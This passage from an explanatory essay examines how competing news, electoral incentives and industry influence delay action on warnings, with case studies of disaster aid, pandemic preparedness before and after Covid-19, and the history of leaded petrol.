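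The ceiling of 16 points comes from comparing reported and unreported disasters that killed and affected similar numbers of people. Eisensee and Strömberg treat it as a ceiling because the reported disasters were probably worse in ways the data don't show. The 70-point estimate is much less certain. Its margin of error includes 20, and the estimate based on the Olympics alone is 110 points, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 100 points.

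Other events probably affected aid mainly through news coverage, rather than by distracting the ambassadors themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by leaving out the busiest third of each year's news, when a crisis might have occupied officials too. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same, though it became much less precise. Leaving out the four most politically charged Olympics also made little difference. The researchers could not establish why officials responded to coverage. Viewers may have pressed for aid, or officials may have wanted good publicity.

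The type of disaster affected coverage far more than the sports calendar did. The networks reported around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but less than 5 per cent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. For every person killed by a volcano, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 to have the same chance of coverage. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) found a similar pattern beyond American television, using data on 3,769 disasters and 466 news sources from 123 countries. Foreign coverage of a country rose by 7.4 per cent in the three days after an earthquake, but there was no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

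The American networks were about 7 per cent more likely to report a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days, so similar disasters did not push each other out. A related disaster elsewhere may therefore help a warning get attention, while an unrelated scandal makes that harder.

### Acting while the public looks elsewhere

Busy news can also change what politicians do at home. *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) compared votes in the US House of Representatives just before and just after 200 natural disasters in the United States. It used the final votes on 1,525 bills, from 2005 to 2017, on which at least one interest group had taken a public position.

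When a disaster struck, the evening news cut its coverage of politics by about 0.6 minutes, from the usual nine or so in a half-hour programme, and took about three days to return to normal. The statistical link between the money members had received from interest groups and whether they voted as those groups wished more than doubled, from 0.020 in the model to about 0.055 on the day of the disaster and 0.045 the day after. The result held for members whose own states had escaped the disaster, so it was not a response to damage at home.

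This does not show that donations buy votes. Members may already have agreed with their donors and felt freer to vote that way when fewer people were watching. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, come closer to showing that constituents lose out, because they also estimated which side each member's constituents were on, using the views of those who had given money to political causes. Across 666 votes, members were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote against their constituents' position when they had received about $11,000 more from groups on the opposite side. On days of major shocks, which here included terrorist attacks and mass shootings as well as natural disasters, the increase was 20.8 points.

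The two teams disagree about whether party leaders also took advantage of these shocks. Balles and colleagues found signs that leaders hurried contentious bills through after a shock under divided government. Kaplan and colleagues looked for a rush of bills, or for more contested ones, and found neither. Both teams used nearly the same records, so their agreement on the main result is weaker confirmation than it looks.

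If the result holds more widely, distraction favours whichever side of a dispute keeps paying attention. When the dispute is over a hazardous product, that side is likely to be the manufacturer, which has staff to follow every clause of a bill, while most customers hear about the bill only through the news.

Unlike natural disasters, some distractions are scheduled in advance. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) examined whether either side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict timed its attacks to avoid American news coverage. It combined daily records of attacks from 2000 to 2011 with a calendar of American elections, inaugurations and sports events unrelated to the conflict. Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2 per cent of the days before such events and 38.7 per cent of other days, according to a summary in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military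 Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017). The number of victims per day was about one and a half times as high on the days before such events as on other days.

Several checks suggest that the timing was deliberate. The pattern appeared in attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not in the targeted killings that the army considered too urgent to postpone. Attacks did not increase before unpredictable events such as earthquakes. They tended to come the day before busy news days, and next-day reports were the most likely to show funerals and interviews with bereaved relatives. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such timing in Palestinian attacks, but Palestinian armed groups had reasons both to seek and to avoid publicity, and several groups acted independently.

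Presidents may do something similar. In *Political economy of attention*, a review of the field, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2025) cite evidence that American presidents are more likely to sign controversial executive orders just before events that will dominate the news. Officials can therefore also use crowding out to their advantage, and a warning that disappears beneath other news may have been timed to do so.

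### Is worry limited too?

Attention is different from worry, since a woman can go a month without thinking about her pension and still be worried about it when someone asks. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Part of the evidence was a small study of Argentine farmers, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate.

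Covid-19 provided a much larger test. Within weeks it became an urgent worry for people almost everywhere, while the climate problem stayed as it was. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions*, found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change on days with more Covid cases and deaths, even though more people were using Twitter and wildfires were burning larger areas of the United States. The climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger when Covid was worse. Smirnov and Hsieh took these findings as support for the hypothesis.

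By contrast, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen during the pandemic. They surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid. Large climate protests took place in London in April 2019, so concern was probably high at the time of the first survey and could have fallen a long way.

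In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to reconcile such findings. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but worry about climate change did not. People who became more worried about Covid tended, if anything, to become more worried about other dangers too. On this evidence, the strict version of the hypothesis is probably wrong about worry, at least for a danger as familiar as climate change, and Smirnov and Hsieh were mostly measuring what people chose to talk about. Researchers have since run experiments on messages about AI risk to look for a similar trade-off among worries about AI.

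Survey wording alone can produce crowding out. If pollsters ask for the most important problem facing the country, as in the polls that Peters and Hogwood used, anyone who answers "the pandemic" cannot also answer "the climate". If they ask how worried people are about each problem, respondents can say they are very worried about all of them. Widespread worry in the second kind of poll is poor evidence that a government will act. The American ambassadors, for example, responded to what was on the news, and viewers could have cared about Indian storm victims without hearing of that particular storm.

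### From weeks of news to decades of policy

The distractions in the three natural experiments lasted only days or weeks, whereas many warnings have gone unheeded for decades. No single competing issue could have kept asbestos off the British agenda from 1898 to 1998, since even the two world wars took up only about ten of those years.

Distraction can last that long only if new issues keep arriving to compete with the warning. Suppose a warning has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting onto the agenda. It will wait ten years on average, and there is a 12 per cent chance that it will still be waiting after twenty. If other issues lower the yearly chance to 7 per cent, the average wait becomes 14 years and the chance of waiting more than twenty nearly doubles, to 23 per cent. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same however long the warning has waited, but it may rise as the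 evidence becomes stronger, or fall if the people who gave the warning retire and take their knowledge with them.

Disaster relief is also unusually urgent and unusually easy to approve. Aid that arrives six months late is of little use, so two weeks of distraction can do permanent harm, whereas a minister who misses one report on asbestos can read the next. Before 2002 an ambassador's declaration initially released at most $25,000, and no industry lobbied against it. News coverage had a large effect because the decision could have gone either way. It would probably have had much less effect on a ban that a whole industry was fighting. Distraction is therefore a more believable explanation for the failure to take cheap steps that few people opposed, such as keeping health records of asbestos workers, than for the failure to ban asbestos.

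Comparisons between places are more informative about long periods. In their review of research on attention, Balles and colleagues describe a study of India in which state governments responded better to falls in food production where more people read newspapers. In the United States, counties with better radio coverage received more relief money in the 1930s, and members of Congress whom the local press covers more closely bring more federal money to their districts. These results suggest that a steady lack of coverage does lasting harm. They are not evidence of crowding out, however, because poor radio reception is not caused by competing news. Competing news also doesn't explain why droughts get so little coverage, since they seldom make the news even in quiet weeks. Removing competing issues from the agenda may therefore do little to draw attention to a slow, dull danger.

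Crowding out could have its most lasting effects during the brief periods when a government is ready to act. If Downs is right, an agency founded during a short alarm may go on watching the danger for years after the public has lost interest. A bill that just misses such a period may have to wait for the next disaster, particularly if voters give politicians little credit for preparing in the meantime. A rival issue that lasts only a fortnight could therefore delay a law by ten years if it came at the wrong time. Nobody knows how often this happens. Eisensee and Strömberg could compare thousands of disasters, but a government seldom gets more than a few chances to pass the same law, and more than the news will have changed between them.

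## Why prevention is politically unrewarding: the case of pandemics

In November 2005 President George W. Bush warned Americans that another flu pandemic was likely at some point and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. Congress approved $3.8 billion within two months and another $2.3 billion the following summer. Officials believed the warning and put it at the top of the agenda. Yet in March 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, American nurses were reusing disposable masks because hospitals had run short. Officials had had more than fourteen years to prepare, so competing news can hardly be the whole reason. A more basic one is that preventing a disaster does little for a politician's career, even when everyone agrees that the disaster is possible.

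### Why a sensible precaution can be bad politics

The argument has four premises.

1. *The cost falls now.* A stockpile of masks comes out of this year's budget, and other departments want the money.
2. *The benefit is an event that does not happen.* If no pandemic comes before the masks expire, the government has nothing to show for them.
3. *Much of the benefit goes to others.* The pandemic may come under a later government, and a laboratory that detects a new virus early protects every country.
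4. *Voters cannot observe the benefit.* Nobody can point to the people who would otherwise have died.

Suppose a stockpile costs £1 billion, lasts 20 years and would save £25 billion in a severe pandemic, which has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year. Its expected saving is 20 × 0.02 × £25 billion, or £10 billion. A government that expects five years in office counts only a quarter of that, £2.5 billion. If half of the saving goes to people abroad, £1.25 billion is left, which is still more than the cost. But if voters give the government credit for only a tenth of what it saves them, its political return is £125 million. With these invented numbers, making the benefits visible to voters would make the stockpile politically worthwhile, but lengthening terms of office would not.

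Richard Posner, an American judge who published a book on catastrophes in 2004, thought that governments neglected many precautions against disasters. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, argued that warning systems and better emergency services would have saved many victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, probably for less than the expected losses from tsunamis. The same argument appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability*, which gives politicians' limited terms as the first reason for inaction. A once-in-a-century disaster has about a 4 per cent chance of happening in any four-year term, so a leader who ignores it will probably finish the term without facing it. Posner also thought that busy officials ignore any risk below some threshold, that small countries wait for large ones to pay, and that most people find very low probabilities hard to think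 about.

The book chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* complains that nobody had even estimated how much of the federal research budget, then about $120 billion a year, was spent on protection against such risks. Terrorism was an exception. Soon after Americans had seen what terrorists could do, federal spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks rose from under $600 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003.

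In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) uses the title phrase for the misperception and mismanagement of catastrophes too rare for people to learn from experience. He contrasts this with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share, such as a fishery. Fishermen can see their catches shrink and may learn to set limits. Wiener gives three causes for the tragedy of the uncommons. First, people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no examples of these catastrophes to recall. Second, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, a numbness that may also contribute to public resignation about nuclear war. Third, the threat of punishment or lawsuits deters nobody if the catastrophe would destroy the courts or bankrupt whoever caused it. Wiener expects experts to worry more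 than the public about such risks, whereas the public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

The best-known test of these incentives is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which covers American storms, floods and earthquakes. It combines county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. It compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings, so a county's usual loyalties and usual weather cannot explain the results.

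Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

The US federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5 per person for the 1988 election to $68 for 2004. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding fire department grants aimed mostly at terrorism.

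To estimate the cost of this neglect, Healy and Malhotra looked at damage in the years after counties received preparedness money. A 1 per cent increase in that money, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage over the next four-year election cycle, or about $49 million. Each dollar therefore saved a little over $7. The saving rises to about $15 when later cycles are counted, allowing for interest and wear on the flood defences. The margin of error on the 0.105 implies a range from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. These figures are averages for past projects, and the next project is probably less valuable than those already built.

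Preparedness spending just before an election won no more votes than earlier spending, which suggests that voters were not indifferent simply because they forgot. Larger projects also won no more votes than small ones. Relief spending won votes when it went to individuals, but not when it went to public purposes such as clearing debris. This may help explain voters' indifference to preparedness spending, which almost always goes to something public, like a levee.

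Public support for flood defences rose for a while after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, Californians voted by 64 per cent to 36 to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had called part of the state's flood risk a "ticking time bomb" even before the hurricane. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters called it the top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the true fall was smaller than these figures suggest, but it was probably still large.

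### Do voters dislike prevention or just not see it?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted government also favoured prevention. Healy and Malhotra had concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but they studied votes and did not survey opinion, so their data cannot establish this.

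Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials are wrong to assume voters will not reward spending on prevention.

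Surveys overstate support for prevention because respondents give up nothing by agreeing with it. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at actual votes and found 11 comparable state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put preparedness slightly below average. Some of the votes also followed a recent disaster, which may have raised support.

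The two studies can be reconciled, because every respondent in the survey learned exactly what the governor had spent, while few voters in a real county know whether Washington has paid for a drainage channel. On this reading, voters like prevention when they hear about it, and the fourth premise explains most of why it goes unrewarded. An American programme of the late 1990s, Project Impact, offers some support. It gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and residents. The Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote in those places by 1.9 per cent relative to other counties between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra caution that something else about the chosen communities could explain the gain.

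Publicity would not be enough if voters had reason to distrust what they heard. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Voters may not know, for example, whether a new levee is meant to protect the town or enrich the governor's friends. In the model, fully rational voters re-elect leaders they know spend too little on prevention, and would punish those who spent more. The survey gives this idea limited support, because respondents rated the risk of misspent money as only a fair-to-good reason to prefer relief over prevention.

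Some officials may have a reason to avoid publicity. House buyers who see a new storm shelter learn that the town gets bad storms. Magontier (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, studied an American scheme in which federal money covers at least three quarters of the cost of such projects. Towns undertook many more of these projects after storms that local newspapers were likely to cover heavily, but none after storms with little coverage. This suggests that officials preferred to keep the risk quiet until the press had revealed it. Countries face a similar penalty for reporting diseases. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

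### What officials knew before Covid-19

Pandemics are a good test because there were many warnings. In 2005 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to improve their ability to detect and report outbreaks. By the 2012 deadline, only about one in five countries said they had done so. In 2008 the US National Intelligence Council described a possible pandemic of a new respiratory disease, probably starting in a crowded region where people live close to animals, such as parts of China. It mentioned the SARS coronavirus as a candidate. Posner (2010), in *From the oil spill to the financial crisis*, included a lethal flu epidemic among potential future disasters. A WHO review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic concluded in 2011 that the world was ill-prepared for a severe one.

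Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019, was among the last and most detailed warnings before Covid-19. In it, 19 federal bodies and 12 states responded to an imaginary flu virus that travellers had brought from China. In the scenario 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Officials were confused about who was in charge, and the country lacked masks, ventilators and the factories to make them quickly. The draft report was dated October, about two months before doctors in Wuhan saw the first known Covid-19 patients.

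In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel the WHO and the World Bank set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, published *A World at Risk*. The board warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect", which resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle.

The 2019 warnings came too late to act on, but the shortage of masks was much older. The government had handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its emergency stockpile in 2009 and replaced few of them. The masks cost less than a dollar each, so replacing them all would have cost under $85 million. Federal grants to state and local health departments for emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation, and a similar programme for hospitals shrank by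 about half. In 2018 the White House dissolved its separate pandemic office and moved the staff to other teams.

The competing concern here was anthrax. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of around $500 million for most of the previous decade. Somebody had mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, so officials could easily picture another attack. The vaccine's manufacturer had also lobbied hard. Distraction and the manufacturer's interests both contributed, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

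Other preparations went well. The money that Congress approved after Bush's speech helped build vaccine factories. Public funds also supported research on coronaviruses and mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of these within a year of seeing the virus's genetic code. Research may be politically easier to fund than masks, because it produces discoveries, jobs and grants even in years without a pandemic.

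### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. Both later had more Covid-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had far fewer.

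This is hard to reconcile with blaming the disaster on neglected preparations, since the country that had neglected them least should then have done best. Part of the explanation is that the index counted plans, laboratories and laws but had no good way to measure whether leaders would use them. The United States also scored very badly on access to health care, and New Zealand's borders were easy to close. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after adjusting for each population's age and for uncounted deaths, higher-scoring countries tended to lose fewer people, but the United States did much worse than expected from its score. Preparation seems to help on the whole, but a government can waste it. More masks would have protected American nurses but would not have settled the arguments between the president, the governors and the health agencies.

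### Did the worst pandemic in a century change the incentive?

In December 2021, while the pandemic was still going on, WHO members agreed to negotiate a treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. The United States had pulled out of the talks in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO.

The agreement is still not in force. The countries that negotiated it postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing both dangerous pathogens and the medicines companies make from them. The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

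WHO members missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries want samples and genetic data to stay with the country or region that supplies them until a manufacturer signs a contract to share the benefits. The European Union's rival plan also includes binding contracts, but it differs on who holds the data and when a company's obligations begin. In September, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). One of the agreement's original negotiators warned that month about the dangers of delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). After two more weeks of talks in November, members still aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO,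 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

Distraction is a poor explanation for this delay. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, notes that a United Nations declaration had called for a conclusion only weeks earlier, and the delegates have talked about little else since July 2025. They disagree about who should give up what. Of the four steps from warning to protection, the treaty has passed priority and is stuck at agreement.

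Budgets since the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that politicians still have little incentive to invest in prevention. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress provided only a small part of it. Congress created a White House pandemic office in 2022, then let parts of the main preparedness law expire the next year. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Experts put the yearly shortfall in international aid for preparedness at about $10.5 billion. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up in 2022 to help fill that gap, had received about $3 billion in pledges by the end of 2024. The WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, a fifth less than it had planned.

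Public support for prevention held up better than the budgets. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on their 100-point scale, and support for relief by 3, but most people still put prevention first. Even among the most sceptical groups in 2021, a majority said the government should have spent more before Covid-19, but those groups supported preventing pandemics less than preventing disasters in general. Unlike building levees, preventing pandemics can involve closing schools or requiring masks. By September 2021 more than half of American states had passed laws limiting health officials' powers, so the pandemic had made some kinds of prevention more controversial.

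Smaller outbreaks have sometimes had more effect. MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government then changed the law so that it could approve tests in an emergency. It approved a Covid-19 test in early February 2020, when the country had fewer than 30 known cases. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, but in 2019 Canadian officials closed an emergency warehouse and threw away about two million expired masks without replacing them. Covid-19 arrived five years after South Korea's outbreak and seventeen years after Canada's, so the effect of an outbreak may fade with time, though two countries are too few to show this.

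## Deliberate diversion: leaded petrol and the control of research

The attention of the Canadian officials who threw away two million masks had drifted since SARS; they did not mean to leave hospitals unprotected. With many dangerous products, however, somebody profits when the public is not paying attention. Some merely take advantage of an existing distraction, as when members of Congress vote with their donors while a disaster fills the news. Others obstruct a warning by deliberately drawing attention away from the danger.

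They can do this in at least three ways. *Manufacturing doubt* means disputing the evidence so that people still discuss the danger but think it unproven. For example, American producers of the metal beryllium hired public relations and "product defence" firms to challenge evidence that legal levels of exposure caused lung disease, according to the European Environment Agency. *Agenda denial* means preventing the question from coming up, perhaps by avoiding an alarming word or silencing critics. *Substitution* means offering people a narrower problem, often a real one, that they can solve without giving up the product. Critics of AI companies allege something similar, that talk of extinction hides the harm AI is doing now. Independent research can settle a manufactured doubt, but it helps less when nobody has asked the question or everyone is working on a different one.

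The companies behind leaded petrol did all three.

### A cure for engine knock

*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the agency's 2013 volume, reports that General Motors (GM) sold fewer cars than Ford in the early 1920s and hoped to compete with a more powerful Cadillac. An engine gets more work out of each gallon if it compresses the petrol and air harder before igniting them. But at higher compression, ordinary petrol burned too violently and made a "knock" that could damage the engine. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) recounts that on 9 December 1921 researchers at a GM laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, added tetraethyl lead to the fuel, and the engine immediately ran more quietly and with more power. One part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300 was enough to have this effect.

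Chemists had known the compound since the 1850s, but GM could still patent its use in petrol. Alcohol also prevented knock, and anyone could distil it. Two months before the discovery, Thomas Midgley, who led GM's research on the problem, drove a car fuelled by petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol to an engineers' meeting, where he said that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". But its price was a large disadvantage, since alcohol made from farm waste would have cost about $2 a gallon.

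In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, which the chemical company DuPont made. They kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and its sales literature, an early case of agenda denial.

Rivalry with Ford helps to explain why GM wanted a better engine, but it explains the choice of lead less well. Because of the patent, GM and its partners could have waited without fearing that someone else would sell leaded petrol instead. They did suspend sales in May 1925 while a committee studied the danger, yet by the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained their additive. They had more to fear from other ways of preventing knock. Ethyl refused to let dealers wholesale its additive if they cut prices or used alcohol in their other fuels, until the American government won a Supreme Court case against the company in 1940.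 Competition mattered mainly because the companies had a profitable product to protect.

### Deaths in the factories and dust in the streets

In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. The service's head, the Surgeon General, asked GM's chairman whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that GM had given the question "very serious consideration" but had collected no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

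GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The contract gave the Ethyl company the right to criticise and approve drafts before publication, and bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their own letters. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gas during the First World War, declined to take part and called for "an absolutely unbiased investigation".

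In late October 1924, workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Within about a week, five of them had died and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six men had also died at DuPont and GM plants. The day after the fifth death at Standard Oil, the Bureau of Mines reported that its animal tests had found no danger to the public.

The deaths put leaded petrol on the front pages as a problem of factory safety. Concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill a worker in days, whereas the dust from exhausts might harm people over many years without anyone noticing. The companies largely dealt with the factory problem through better ventilation and sealed machinery, but the only sure way to deal with the dust was to stop selling the product.

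### One day in Washington

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the companies and their critics together. For much of the morning they discussed whether workers could make and mix the additive safely, according to the verbatim record in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). In the afternoon Joseph Aub of Harvard said that exhaust was by far the greater problem. He calculated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year if all American petrol contained the additive.

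Henderson estimated that someone who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic might inhale half a milligram of lead daily. He cited another expert's opinion that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning, and garage workers would absorb far more than people in the street. In a speech a month earlier, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

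Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, doubted that anyone could enforce precautions across a whole country when even well-run factories had cases. She urged chemists to find a substitute. She pointed out that during the First World War Britain had replaced a poisonous coating for fighter planes after 12 deaths, even though it desperately needed the planes.

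The companies replied that the burden of proof lay with their critics, so inconclusive evidence should not stop sales. Robert Kehoe, a physician studying the additive for the industry, promised that Ethyl would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God" and said only proof should stop it. Aub, in contrast, wanted proof of safety first.

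Both rules have serious drawbacks. No study can rule out every possible harm, so a company required to prove complete safety might wait for ever. But requiring proof of harm means exposing the public to get it. One doctor at the conference asked how a committee could study the effects of leaded petrol if nobody was selling it. Haven Emerson of Columbia University answered that it could be tested in garages without resuming sales to the whole country. A limited trial like this would have been a sensible compromise if it had lasted long enough.

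The delegates asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their investigation entirely with public money, and present the results to a second public conference. They also welcomed Ethyl's decision to suspend sales. Cumming could not have ordered the suspension, because federal law did not let his agency restrict the trade even if the additive proved harmful. Henderson said the government would have had full authority if petrol had been a food.

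### What a seven-month study could show

The committee reported in January 1926, and the U.S. Public Health Service published its findings in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). After studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, the committee saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the danger could grow if use became widespread. It urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

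The result was reassuring only to the extent that such a study was likely to detect a real danger. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance beforehand that leaded petrol harmed the public, and that a seven-month study had a 20 per cent chance of detecting such harm and no chance of a false alarm. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of harm only to about 44 per cent. If the study instead had a 90 per cent chance of detecting harm, the same result would lower the probability to about 9 per cent. So whoever decides the length and size of a study can influence public opinion a good deal without falsifying anything.

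The Public Health Service never carried out the long-term research. Needleman and Gee recount that the industry paid for nearly all studies of the additive for about forty years. Kehoe directed the main laboratory, which Ethyl, DuPont and GM had founded with $130,000. The arrangement was open. Government officials had helped to plan Kehoe's first follow-up study, in which he cited a passage of the 1926 bulletin about continuing the work at the industry's expense under official supervision.

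### Normal and natural lead

By the time of the conference, Kehoe had already run into his central problem, which was lead in the control group. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs, but they turned out to contain about as much lead as untreated animals. The same room had held returned cans of the additive, and he concluded that contaminated dust had spoiled the experiment.

He then told the delegates about ten men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Their urine and faeces contained as much lead as those of men who had been exposed to it. Aub and his Harvard colleague David Edsall thought Kehoe must have made a technical mistake, because their group had found that healthy people seldom excreted lead. Kehoe later found lead in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that lead was naturally present in the human body and harmless in small amounts.

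Kehoe was probably right, and his critics wrong, about nearly everyone carrying some lead. But people also absorbed lead from paint, pipes and glazed pots, so his comparison groups, like his guinea pigs, were already contaminated. Comparing those groups with exposed workers could not show what an uncontaminated body would be like, or how healthy it would be.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to establish that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples and became curious about where so much of it came from. He and his colleagues studied old ice from Greenland, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies, and found that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as people had before industry. In a 1965 paper he argued that the usual amount of lead in people was "typical" but not natural, and might be harming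 those who had no obvious symptoms. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

Patterson said representatives of Ethyl offered him research money for results that would help the company. He refused, and afterwards lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the European Environment Agency chapter, was a party to this dispute. In 1979 he linked higher levels of lead in children's milk teeth with lower IQ, and the industry attacked his work and his character. His account of the companies' motives therefore needs more caution than his account of what they put in writing.

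### The end of leaded petrol

Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about sixty to take it out. It came out partly because GM's interests had changed. GM sold Ethyl in 1962 and announced in 1970 that, to meet new pollution limits, it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which contain platinum that lead ruins.

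The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded that year, also wanted a rule based on health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. It proposed one in 1972, interpreting the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. The official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support the rule in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1976. The appeal judges said that under such a law regulation should come before the harm, in effect rejecting the standard of proof that the industry had asked for in 1925.

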